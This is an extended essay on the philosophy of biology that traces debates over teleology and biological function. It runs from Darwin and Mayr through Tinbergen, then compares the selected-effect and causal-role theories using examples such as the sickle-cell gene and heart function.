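Scholars disagree about whether Darwin removed purpose from biology or gave it a new basis. The historian Michael Ghiselin thought Darwin had removed it, and in a foreword to Darwin's book on orchids he dismissed as a "myth" the idea that Darwin had brought teleology back into biology. Lennox (1993), in *Darwin was a Teleologist*, replied that Darwin himself had helped to create this myth, if it was one.

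In 1874 Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin's, wrote in *Nature* that Darwin had done natural science a great service by bringing teleology back to it. Darwin answered, "What you say about Teleology pleases me especially", and added that he did not think anyone else had noticed the point.

Lennox also looks at how Darwin explained particular traits, such as the flowers of primroses and cowslips. Some plants have a long style, the stalk that leads to the pollen-receiving stigma, and others have a short one. Darwin pollinated flowers by hand and found that pollen from the opposite form gave the most seed. Lennox lays out his reasoning about cowslips in five steps:

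1. Cowslips come in two forms.
2. Having two forms makes crosses between the forms more common, and fertilization within a form less common.
3. Crosses between the forms are more fertile and produce more vigorous offspring.
4. Natural selection would therefore favor having two forms.
5. So cowslips come in two forms because this promotes crossing between plants.

Darwin called the promotion of crossing the "final cause" of the arrangement. He used the term deliberately, since he had asked himself in an early notebook whether it was an "anomaly in me to talk of Final Causes", and he kept using the term in the *Origin* and afterwards.

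Gray and Darwin meant different things by teleology. Gray thought that God guided variation in useful directions. In 1860 Darwin wrote to Gray that he could not believe a kind and all-powerful God had deliberately created wasps whose young feed inside living caterpillars. In 1868 he compared variations to stones fallen from a cliff. A builder can choose the ones that suit a house, but they did not break into those shapes for that purpose.

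Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had promoted teleology or undermined it. The historian John Beatty, whose survey Lennox uses, found that Gray praised Darwin for promoting it, while the anatomist Albert von Kölliker blamed him for doing so. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz praised him for undermining it, and the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer blamed him for that. Lennox argues that they disagreed because they knew only two kinds of teleology, one relying on a designer and the other on a vital force, and Darwin's was neither.

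Ghiselin (1994), in *Darwin's language may seem teleological, but his thinking is another matter*, argued that Darwin was a teleologist only under a definition of the word that ignores Darwin's contribution to science. He thought Darwin's talk of final causes was metaphor. Lennox responded in the same journal with *Teleology by another name*.

Ghiselin and Lennox agree that no mind or vital force shaped the cowslip. They disagree about whether an explanation is teleological if it cites a benefit but nobody's intention. Lennox seems to have the stronger case on Darwin's practice, because the last step of the cowslip argument would be false if crossing were useless. Ghiselin can still reply that "because" refers there to ordinary past causes. But that suggests Darwin explained how a purpose could be real, and it doesn't make his use of the term metaphorical. Ariew similarly argues that Darwin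 kept part of Aristotle's teleology without Plato's craftsman.

### The warbler's departure

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration on the night of August 25. He gave four causes:

- Warblers eat insects, and this one would starve if it tried to spend the winter in New Hampshire.
- Through the history of its species, it had acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues. A screech owl nesting nearby had no such constitution and stayed.
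- The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave.
- A mass of cold air arrived that day.

Mayr called the short days and cold air *proximate* causes, because they act on the bird itself. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic constitution *ultimate* causes, because they reflect thousands of generations of selection. He thought biologists had wasted much effort arguing about "the" cause of something when one meant a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one. For example, earlier writers explained a tadpole's growing legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered with the discovery that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpoles makes them grow legs. Both explanations can be true, since a hormone could trigger the growth of legs and the trait could have spread because frogs need legs on land.

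Mayr called the warbler's behavior purposeful because a genetic program controls it, and he compared the bird to a computer programmed to respond appropriately to its inputs. But he insisted that "natural selection is definitely not" purposive.

The starvation on Mayr's list never happened to this warbler, so it can't have made the bird leave. To treat starvation as a cause, we have to say that warblers which stayed behind in the past died and left fewer young. *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2013) makes the general objection that "functions are not causes", though a history of selection is.

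Mayr's word "ultimate" also covers two questions. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?" and recommends dropping "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous. A trait can have an evolutionary history without being for anything. For example, several percent of the people on the Pacific atoll of Pingelap see no color at all, probably because a typhoon in the 1770s left about twenty survivors and one of them carried the mutation. That history would explain how total color blindness became common there, even though the trait has no purpose.

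### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal behavior, proposed that biologists ask four separate questions about any behavior: what causes it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what its survival value is. According to Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, Tinbergen took three of the questions from the biologist Julian Huxley and added the one about development.

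Tinbergen also insisted that experiments can test survival value. Black-headed gulls carry the broken shells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. He and his colleagues laid out gulls' eggs with a broken shell nearby, and predators took 42% of the eggs that had a shell 15 cm away and 21% of those that had one 2 m away. The white inside of a shell seems to reveal the nest to predators.

Tinbergen had four questions and Aristotle had four causes, so textbooks sometimes derive one list from the other. Hladký and Havlíček (2013), in *Was Tinbergen an Aristotelian?*, found no mention of Aristotle in either Tinbergen's or Huxley's work, but thought the two lists matched surprisingly well. The table shows how they paired them, using the warbler as an example.

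| Tinbergen's question | For the warbler | Aristotle's cause |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What makes it leave tonight? | Efficient |
| Survival value | What good does leaving do? | Final |
| Evolution | How did its lineage come to migrate? | Formal |
| Development | How did this bird become able to migrate? | Material |

Survival value and the final cause match best, since both concern what a trait does for the animal. They still differ, because for Aristotle an end must be good for the thing that has it, while selection requires only that a trait increase reproduction. For example, mating can help a male honeybee reproduce even though it kills him.

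Tinbergen's question about causation matches Aristotle's efficient cause well for a behavior, since the cold air was the source of a change. The match is weaker for an organ, because the efficient cause of a heart is its development in the embryo, which Tinbergen would put under another question.

Hladký and Havlíček pair evolution with form because a question about how a trait evolved is also a question about why descendants resemble their ancestors. This seems strained, because Aristotle thought that species had always existed. He could not have explained the finger bones in whales' flippers by their descent from land mammals. The pairing of development with matter is weaker still, since none of Tinbergen's questions is about what an animal is made of. It relies on Aristotle's theory of the mother's role in reproduction, and Hladký and Havlíček admit that development and matter can't simply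 be equated.

The lists are alike in that their answers don't compete, but this doesn't make the answers independent. Taborsky objects that survival value can't be a separate topic from evolution because it helps drive evolution. Tinbergen had already conceded this, calling his classification "pragmatic rather than logical".

### Peacocks, earthworms and sticklebacks

Mayr later used his distinction to argue that biologists could explain evolution without studying how organisms develop. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, agree with Mayr that how-questions and why-questions need different answers, but they reject this claim. They argue that Mayr's warbler example made it look plausible because the seasons affect selection on the warbler, while its migration doesn't change the seasons.

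A peacock's tail is different because it evolves through peahens' preferences for certain males, and those preferences evolve along with it. A peahen's choice is both a proximate cause of her mating and a source of selection on tails, and it depends partly on her experience as she grows up. Earthworms change the soil they live in, so selection on worms today depends partly on how earlier worms changed the soil. In humans, dairy farming created selection for the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Laland and colleagues call this *reciprocal causation*, and they suspect that most of biology works this way.

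Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they attack, and that standard theory already accounts for their examples. The first objection has some force, since Laland and colleagues had called the peahens' preference the "ultimate explanation" of the tail. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on why people punish cheats, also concludes that reciprocal causation presupposes Mayr's distinction.

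Laland and colleagues replied in 2013 that they had never denied that such cases could be described in Mayr's terms. The real disagreement, they said, was about whether development helps determine the direction of evolution. Sticklebacks that colonized lakes after the last ice age repeatedly lost their pelvic bones. The usual explanation is that natural selection favored the same change in similar lakes. But a gene that controls the pelvis mutates unusually often, so mutation may have repeatedly produced that change. Laland and colleagues don't insist on this explanation, since the ancestral fish may already have carried the variants, but they think Mayr's scheme discourages biologists from considering it.

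The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci gives a sensible way to settle this in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*. An evolutionary explanation can leave development out if variation is equally likely in every direction, because selection alone then determines the direction of change, but not if some variants arise much more readily than others. So Dickins and Barton are right that the distinction survives, and Laland and colleagues are right that Mayr's dismissal of development doesn't follow from it. This limits explanations by purpose, because a trait's benefit explains less about it when development offers few alternatives. Losing the pelvis may have helped the sticklebacks, but that alone might not explain why they lost it in the same way each time.

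### Why this bird?

Selection explains why warblers in New Hampshire migrate. Does it also explain why Mayr's own warbler did?

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why any particular individual has it. He imagines a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam does, because Sam could already read at that level before he was admitted. In the same way, selection removes the warblers that don't migrate, but it doesn't turn any of them into migrants. An individual warbler tends to migrate because it inherited the genes for migration from its parents.

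Karen Neander replied in 1988, and again in the 1990s, that Sober's classroom analogy leaves out the accumulation of changes. A complex trait needs many changes, and selection for the early ones makes the later ones more likely to arise in animals that already have them. Suppose that mutation B is useful only to animals that have mutation A, and that B occurs in one birth in a million. In a population of a million with A at 1%, there are 10,000 carriers, so the combination arises about once in 100 generations. Once selection has raised A to 99%, the combination arises about once per generation. Selection therefore helps explain how eyes came to exist at all, as well as why they are common.

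Neander seems clearly right about that, and Sober's comparison with an admission rule understates what selection does. But the argument is about how likely the combination is to arise somewhere in the population, and it is harder to extend to one particular animal. The animal in which B first occurred already had A from its parents, and would have had it even if most of its neighbors had lacked it.

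The rest of the dispute depends on what could have been different about a given individual. Many philosophers believe that Mayr's warbler could not have had different parents. If so, then without past selection a different bird would probably have existed in its place, rather than the same bird without the urge to leave. On that view, selection explains why there are migrating warblers, but not why this one migrates. Someone who thinks the same bird could have had different parents can give selection a larger role.

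Sober's view matters for anyone who wants to define a part's function by the selection that produced it. If he is right, people have hearts because hearts pumped blood in the past, but you have one because of your parents, as Aristotle said.

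## Function as the reason a trait is there

Natural selection explains why people have hearts by what their ancestors' hearts did. Many philosophers now think this history also gives the heart its function, so that "the heart is for pumping blood" is a short way of saying why hearts exist. This view became popular only after an earlier generation of philosophers had tried to treat such sentences as explanations and made bad arguments.

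### A heart or some other pump

In the 1950s many philosophers of science held that to explain a fact is to infer it from premises that include a general law. Carl Hempel, the German-born philosopher who did most to develop this view, asked in 1959 whether explanations by function could meet the standard. Applied to the heart, his reconstruction looks roughly like this:

1. This animal is in good working order.
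2. It can be in good working order only if its blood circulates.
3. If it has a heart, its blood circulates.
4. Therefore, it has a heart.

The conclusion that the animal has a heart doesn't follow, because something else could be moving the blood. Lancelets, which are small fishlike sea animals, have no true heart and move their blood by contracting their vessels. Some patients whose hearts have failed live for months on a mechanical pump. Hempel concluded that the premises show only that the animal has *something* that circulates its blood. Aristotle's saw example has the same problem, since sawing requires a hard material but not necessarily iron.

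In 1961 the American philosopher Ernest Nagel made the argument valid by using a stronger premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. That premise is false, because lancelets and mechanical pumps move blood without a heart.

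Nagel's premise is true if it covers only mammals in their natural state. But the argument doesn't explain why mammals have hearts. A doctor who feels a pulse can correctly infer that the patient has a heart, but the pulse doesn't explain why the patient has one.

### X is there because it does Z

Larry Wright offered a solution in the 1973 paper that describes the washer switch that never worked. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, attributes Wright's success partly to a looser idea of explanation, in which an explanation must make some alternatives less likely but need not exclude them all. Ice on a road can explain why a car skidded, even if most cars on it did not. Similarly, pumping could explain why animals have hearts, even though another kind of pump was possible.

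On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to hemoglobin, but its function there is to release energy from food. The condition about results excludes binding as the function, because binding is how the oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there.

The other condition separates functions from lucky benefits. Hearts make sounds as well as pump blood, and doctors have saved many lives by listening to those sounds. If a function were any contribution to an animal's survival, making sounds would be a function of the heart. On Wright's analysis it isn't, because hearts were there long before doctors listened to them. In Voltaire's *Candide* (1759), Dr. Pangloss believes that noses exist to support spectacles. Noses support spectacles well because people shaped spectacles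 to fit noses.

A lucky benefit can look like an adaptation. Many invertebrates end up smaller when they develop in warm conditions, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Small fruit flies dry out more easily than large ones, so large size helps in dry air. In a Middle Eastern population that the biologist Richard Levins discussed in 1968, the cool places are also the dry ones, so the flies grow large where it helps them. Around Puerto Rico the dry places are warm, so the same metabolism makes the flies small where they would benefit from being large. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting size to humidity is not a function of the metabolism, even in the flies that benefit.

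### A hose, a rock and a copy

Wright's formula also assigns functions to things that plainly have none. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine. Before he can mend it, the gas knocks him out. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the leak. By Wright's formula, the function of the leak is to release gas.

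Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock. Without that load, the current would wash the small rock away. So the small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, but nobody would say that this is its function.

Millikan's theory of copied things, which covers organs as well as boats, deals with such cases, as does a similar theory that the Australian philosopher Karen Neander developed independently in the early 1980s. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says that a function of an organ is, roughly, something its ancestors did that helped to spread the genes responsible for it. Neander, who mentions natural selection explicitly, defines a trait's function as whatever earlier traits of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce and so caused selection of the genes behind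 the trait. Both are *selected-effect* theories. The small rock is not a copy of earlier rocks that held up other rocks, and the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so neither has a function.

The theory also clarifies Wright's "because". Wright insisted that "X is there because it does Z" does not simply mean that things like X did Z in the past. Millikan objects that he never explained how one present fact could cause another. In a selected-effect theory, past performances of Z cause X to be there now.

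Descent and selection are not quite enough to give a trait a function. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, discusses a fruit fly gene called *segregation distorter*. A male with one copy would normally pass it on in half of his sperm, but the gene disables sperm that don't carry it, so it ends up in 95 to 99% of his working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. The gene survives because it disables sperm, yet biologists don't call this its function. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that a function must also benefit the larger system that contains the trait, here the fly. Neander's definition already includes this requirement, since it mentions the reproduction of the organism's ancestors.

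These repairs make the theory narrower than Wright's. An animal can acquire a useful habit that none of its ancestors had, and a theory that depends on ancestors needs an extra clause to give such a habit a function.

### Hearts that cannot pump

A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. Millikan thinks rival theories fail mainly because they cannot account for such cases. On her theory, the diseased heart belongs with healthy hearts because it comes from the same line of copies, which exists partly because its earlier members pumped blood. Resemblance alone would not be enough, since driftwood that looks like an oar is not a defective oar.

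A trait can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but fertilizing eggs is their function, because the few that succeeded in each generation are why sperm exist today.

A rival theorist could say that a part's function is what it does under normal conditions. Millikan argues that an animal's normal conditions have to be something like "the conditions in which its ancestors' behavior helped them survive", which brings history back in. She rejects three other definitions. The average conditions in the universe are nearly empty space, close to absolute zero. If normal conditions were the average for the species, and someone threw all mice but one into outer space, the normal behavior of the remaining mouse would be to explode. If they were the best conditions for survival, a mouse's normal world would have no cats. Garson has argued more broadly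 that the most influential theories meant to avoid history still rely on it. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson misinterprets these theories.

The American philosopher Paul Davies thinks the selected-effect theory can't account for malfunction. If selection for pumping defines what a heart is, he argues, then something that can't pump isn't a heart at all, so it can't be a bad heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that a trait's structure helps determine its type. That seems right, and it matches medical practice. A surgeon can recognize a badly malformed heart by its position, tissue and attached vessels before finding out how well it pumps.

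### What Harvey knew

William Harvey published his account of the heart more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so Harvey can't have meant that natural selection favored hearts for pumping. Nagel, Boorse and Wright all used this as an objection to defining function by selection.

Millikan compares her definition of function with the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, since she isn't analyzing ordinary usage. People could recognize water before anyone knew its composition, and Harvey could likewise recognize a function without knowing what makes something a function. Neander, by contrast, thought philosophers should analyze what people mean. But she held that the relevant people are the scientists who now use the term, so Harvey's ignorance is no objection to her analysis.

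Millikan's reply seems safer, since many physiologists talk about functions without thinking about evolution. But the comparison with water is not perfect, because if Paley had been right and God had designed the heart, we would still say that hearts have a function. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot allowed for this at the beginning of the twentieth century. He held that functions are selected effects, but he counted intelligent design as a kind of selection. *Edmond Goblot's (1858–1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* credits him with anticipating the modern theory but argues that this broad version cannot be right.

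Millikan accepts a stranger consequence of her theory. Suppose some scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of you. The double's heart would pump blood as well as yours does, but by her definition it would have no function, because it has no ancestors. Many people find this absurd. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She points out that nothing remotely as complex as a human body has ever come about without the right kind of history, so in the real world the signs of purpose are reliable.

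This is a reasonable defense of a scientific definition. But if the double's heart began to fail, a doctor would treat it as a failing heart, and it would be perverse to object that the heart was never supposed to pump. Medicine seems to need some idea of a heart working badly that doesn't depend on where the heart came from.

### Feathers and recent history

A trait can spread for one reason and persist for another. Feathers may have spread at first because they helped in mating displays, later because they kept animals warm, and only after that because they were good for flying. In 1982 the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word *exaptation* for a trait that comes to have a use selection did not originally shape it for. Biologists had been calling such traits "preadaptations", a term Gould and Vrba disliked because it suggested the trait had been preparing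 for its later use.

Godfrey-Smith defines a trait's function as the effect for which recent selection has kept it in the population. On this theory, the feathers in an eagle's wing are for flying, and the useless remnants of eyes in blind cavefish have no function. If a trait's function were instead the effect that first made it spread, the feathers might be for display. If any past selection were enough, the eye remnants would be for seeing. The theory also fits Tinbergen's distinction between a trait's evolution and its survival value.

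In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking theory, in which a trait's function is the effect that makes it likely to succeed under selection from now on. Godfrey-Smith considers this the best of the forward-looking theories but still a mistake, because he wants a function to explain why the trait exists now, which future success can't do.

Critics rightly complain that "recent" is vague. A bigger difficulty is that selection needs variation. If every animal of a species has had the same version of an enzyme throughout the recent period, there has been no recent selection for it. Buller notes that studies of wild populations have found selection on many features of body form, but on few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because physiological and biochemical traits vary much less. He therefore defends a weaker theory, on which a hereditary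 trait has a function if it helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce, even if there was never a rival trait for selection to eliminate.

On Buller's version, an essential enzyme has a function, as any biochemist would say. That function no longer explains why animals have this enzyme rather than another, but it can still explain why they have it at all, since their ancestors would have died without it. The difference hardly matters for hearts, because some babies are born with heart defects, and before modern surgery many of them died young.

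### When an advantage depends on numbers

A selected-effect theory is attractive because a trait's function is supposed to explain why the trait exists. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that in many common cases the function doesn't explain this. Their co-author Paul Griffiths had published his own version of the theory in 1993. They apply the theory to populations rather than single animals, which avoids Sober's question about why one particular bird has its traits.

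Christie and colleagues begin with an example Garson uses, the stripes of zebras, which seem to deter biting flies. If flies always avoid stripes, the theory works well. Striped zebras suffer fewer bites, leave more young and eventually replace plain ones. But suppose the flies can evolve too, and they specialize in plain animals because most of their hosts are plain. Stripes then protect zebras only because stripes are rare. If most hosts had stripes, the flies would specialize in striped animals instead. The function of the stripes is to deter flies in both cases, but in the second, citing that function leaves out the most important part of the explanation. Christie and colleagues don't claim that the second case is true of zebras.

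Some Gouldian finches, which live in northern Australia, have red heads and others have black heads. The red-headed birds have more testosterone and drive the others away from nesting holes. But the more red-headed birds there are, the more time and energy they spend fighting each other and the less they put into raising their young. In the wild there is about one red-headed bird for every three black-headed ones. On the selected-effect theory, the function of the extra testosterone is to win nesting holes. Christie and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have it rather than all of them.

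Their third case is annual plants whose seeds sprout in different years, so that a drought can't kill them all. Suppose the size of one plant's line is multiplied by 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a more cautious rival's is multiplied by 0.71 every year. The first plant has the higher average, 0.75, but after one good year and one bad year its line is at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 of its original numbers, while the rival's is at 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.504. Christie and colleagues argue that a function describes only the conditions in which a trait does well, while the explanation here has to include good and bad years together. This case is less convincing than the finches, because we could say that the function of the cautious strategy is to limit losses over a run of years.

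### The sickle-cell gene

The sickle-cell gene is a variant of a gene for hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with one copy have considerable protection against severe malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anemia. Biologists describe the protection as a function. Jared Diamond, for example, wrote in 1994 of the gene's "protective function", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

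Suppose that, in a place with a lot of malaria, people without the gene leave 15% fewer children than people with one copy, and people with two copies leave 85% fewer. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The fitness of each group, relative to people with one copy, is then:

| Copies of the gene | Relative fitness | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 15%, to malaria |
| One | 1 | None |
| Two | 0.15 | 85%, to anemia |

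Everyone has two copies of the hemoglobin gene, one from each parent. Let *q* be the proportion of all copies in the population that are of the sickle type. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a sickle copy has a probability of *q* of being paired with another sickle copy and 1 − *q* of being paired with an ordinary one. The average fitness of a sickle copy is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.15 = 1 − 0.85q,

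and the average fitness of an ordinary copy is

(1 − q) × 0.85 + q × 1 = 0.85 + 0.15q.

When the sickle gene is rare, it does much better than the ordinary one. At *q* = 1%, its average fitness is about 0.99, against about 0.85 for the ordinary gene, so it spreads quickly. At *q* = 30%, the averages are 0.745 and 0.895, so it declines. The two are equal when 1 − 0.85*q* = 0.85 + 0.15*q*, so the gene settles at *q* = 15%.

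At that point about 72% of babies have no copy of the gene and so lack the protection, 25.5% have one copy, and 2.25%, or about one in 44, have two copies and anemia. Selection can't give everyone exactly one copy, because when both parents have one, on average a quarter of their children have two and a quarter have none.

Does the protection alone explain why the gene is at 15%? If malaria costs people without the gene a fraction *s* of their fitness and anemia costs people with two copies a fraction *t*, the same calculation gives

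q = s / (s + t).

The result equals the loss to malaria here only because the two losses happen to add up to 100%. With *s* still at 15%, the gene would settle at 13% if two copies always killed before adulthood, and at 33% if they reduced fitness by only 30%. If two copies did no harm, the gene would replace the ordinary one completely. It protects people from malaria equally well in all these cases, so the protection can't explain the 15%.

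But the protection does explain why the gene is there at all. If malaria disappeared, *s* and the equilibrium frequency would both be zero. The gene's frequency would fall from 15% to about 13.3% in one generation, then keep declining more slowly as it became rarer.

### How much a function has to explain

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha gives a similar reply in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (2022). He agrees that a function doesn't fully explain a trait when the trait's advantage depends on how common it is, but he points out that this is also true in simple cases. A full explanation of why fish have gills, for example, would have to mention the ancestral population, the genes involved and the alternatives to gills. The theory requires only that someone who knew the whole history could work out the function from it, not the reverse.

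Christie and colleagues also describe finches whose history gives the red-headed birds no function. If red-headed birds found a colony and a few black-headed ones arrive later, the red-headed birds decline until the two types are in balance, without ever having an advantage. The sickle-cell gene could have a similar history, starting at 30% in a small founding group and falling to 15%. Okasha replies that selection can maintain a trait that it never caused to spread. This must be true of the gene, because it would have kept falling below 15% if it did not protect against malaria.

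Several others also defended the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson argues that Christie and colleagues misunderstand what functions are supposed to explain. Given the long debate about final causes, he thinks it is often necessary to cite a trait's recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full explanation is more complicated. Kingsbury argues that any degree of selection for an effect is enough to make it a function.

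Christie and colleagues warned that weak requirements for a function would count too many effects as functions. For example, stethoscopes have saved lives, so heart sounds might be slightly relevant to why hearts exist. But selection for heart sounds would require that some people had more children because their hearts were more audible, and there is no reason to believe this happened.

In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, Dewey asks why a selected effect should be the function if it is only one of several things needed to explain how common a trait is. Anemia is as necessary as malaria for explaining the 15%. The best answer is probably that protection against malaria explains why the gene is there at all, while anemia explains why it isn't more common. Wright's formula was about why a thing is there, so it picks out the protection as the function.

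Okasha thinks the theory has a real problem with populations that never settle down. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories, which lets them beat the blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak into the orange males' territories to mate. Blue males, who defend smaller territories, beat the yellow ones. Each color therefore becomes more common until the color that beats it takes over, a cycle that the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996.

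Okasha thinks the lizards' strategies have no functions because, at any moment, most of the lizards are using one that is declining. On a selected-effect theory, each strategy has a function because each had an advantage at some point in the past. If a function also required a present advantage, the strategies would gain and lose their functions as the cycle continued.

This intuition is not as strong as Okasha suggests. It seems natural to say that a yellow male's resemblance to a female is for getting past orange males, even in a bad year, when there are few of them. Yellow males would have died out by then if they had never had good years.

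## Function as contribution to a larger system

Philosophers who define function by past selection assume that a thing's function should help explain why the thing exists. In 1975, Cummins rejected that assumption for everything except artifacts. On his theory, the function of the heart helps explain how the body can do things such as supply its tissues with oxygen, while genetics and evolution explain why bodies contain hearts.

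### What a function explains

Cummins thinks philosophers who explained organs by their functions overlooked the difference between showing that an organ is present and explaining why it is there. A pulse shows that a patient has a heart but doesn't explain why the heart is there. Similarly, we can infer from photosynthesis that a plant contains chlorophyll, but photosynthesis doesn't explain why the chlorophyll is there.

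Cummins rejects the view that natural selection links what a part does to why it is there. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out the water that keeps seeping into single-celled organisms in ponds. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is losing water. He infers that whatever produces vacuoles does so regardless of what they do. On his account, an organism has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one, and mutations change such plans whether or not the change is useful. Selection can "trim the set" of plans but can't rewrite any of them.

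McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, agrees with Cummins about the main purpose of functional analysis but rejects this argument because it shows at most why an individual organism has a part, which was Sober's point about the warbler. A part's usefulness still affects which genetic plans survive. This seems right, so a heart's function could help explain both why hearts exist and, as Cummins proposes, what the larger system can do.

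### Taking the circulation apart

Some capacities follow directly from a general law. A cork rises in water because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and no part of the cork has a special role in this. To explain other capacities, we break them into simpler ones. An assembly line can build a car although no single worker can, because each worker can do one step and the steps are done in the right order. A worker's function on the line is the step we cite in this explanation, whatever else the worker can do.

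Cummins defines function in general this way. The function of *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis A of how *s* is able to do G, if and only if

- *x* can do F in *s*, and
- A adequately and appropriately explains how *s* can do G, in part by citing the capacity of *x* to do F there.

Let *s* be the human circulatory system and G the delivery of oxygen to the tissues. Hemoglobin in the blood picks up oxygen in the lungs and carries it, the heart pumps the blood, valves keep it moving one way, and the thin walls of the capillaries let the oxygen out. A resting heart pumps about 70 ml per beat and beats about 70 times a minute, so it moves 4.9 liters a minute. A liter of blood from the lungs carries about 200 ml of oxygen, so the tissues receive about 980 ml a minute, roughly four times what a resting body uses. We can also use the analysis to predict what will happen if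 a part changes. With half the usual hemoglobin, the same heartbeat delivers only 490 ml a minute, which is still enough at rest but leaves much less to spare for exertion such as climbing stairs.

Relative to this analysis, the function of the heart is to pump. Pumping is itself a capacity we can analyze. A patch of cells sets the rhythm, the chambers contract in turn, and each muscle cell shortens because protein filaments inside it slide past each other. Cummins expected such analyses to continue until general laws could provide the explanation, as they do for the cork.

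On this analysis, a part's function does not depend on its ancestry, so a mechanical pump that replaces the heart has the same function as the heart, and so does the heart of Millikan's accidental double. The theory also applies to spare parts, which were a problem for Nagel's view that a part with a function must be necessary. Your left kidney has the function of removing waste from your blood, even though your right kidney could do this alone.

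### Noise, dirt and tumors

The theory seems to count too many effects as functions. Cummins considers an analysis of the circulatory system's noise in which each part contributes its own sound and the heart contributes the throb. Throbbing audibly would then seem to be a function of the heart. He answers that such an analysis has little point. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and that the organization connecting the parts is complex. Explaining a machine's ability to solve logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros meets all three criteria much better than explaining a noise by smaller noises.

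Paul Griffiths raised the case of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The same answer applies, since the dirt's capacity is hardly simpler than the pipe's. Cummins admits that this answer makes functions a matter of degree, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find the restriction vague. Davies offers a stricter restriction, under which only the parts of hierarchically organized systems have functions.

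Tumors are a harder case because they pass both tests. Many tumors release a protein that makes nearby blood vessels grow toward them, which helps the tumors grow. An analysis of tumor growth can be as intricate as one of the circulation, so on Cummins's theory the protein has the function of attracting blood vessels. In *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, Bourgeois (2014) objects that conditions like these allow nearly any effect to count as a function in a minimally complex system.

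A defender of the contribution theory can accept that the protein has a function in the tumor. Cancer researchers ask what the protein does for the tumor without thinking that the tumor is good for the patient, and the answer led to drugs that block the protein. The example may not favor the rival selected-effect theory, because tumor cells reproduce and compete, and cells that attract a blood supply can leave more descendants. Its defenders can deny that the protein has a function only by requiring that a function benefit the whole organism, the same requirement that excluded the sperm-disabling gene in fruit flies.

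The other standard objection concerns malfunction. On Cummins's account, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so pumping is not the function of a heart that can't pump. Cummins accepts this, and Davies goes further and says that natural traits "cannot malfunction". On Davies's view, we expect a diseased heart to pump only because similar organs do, which is close to what Descartes said about the badly made clock. Ron Amundson and George Lauder add that anatomists classify organs by structure and common ancestry, which is how they match a bat's wing to a human arm, so a heart that can't pump is still a heart.

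Defining function as contribution to a larger system leaves open why a surgeon calls a failing heart bad. Perhaps a physiologist doesn't need to call it bad. If the heart pumps only two liters a minute, that helps explain why the patient is breathless, and the patient, not the physiologist, objects to it. This is a plausible account of physiology, but it makes disease depend on what somebody wants, which many doctors would resist.

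### A disposition to survive

Bigelow and Pargetter wanted an organism's functions to be independent of what researchers find interesting. They point out that people like rainbows, but making rainbows is plainly not the function of mist. On their 1987 theory, a trait has a biological function when it gives an organism a propensity that makes survival more likely in its natural habitat. A propensity may never show itself. A fragile glass may never break, and a bee's sting has a function even though most bees never use theirs.

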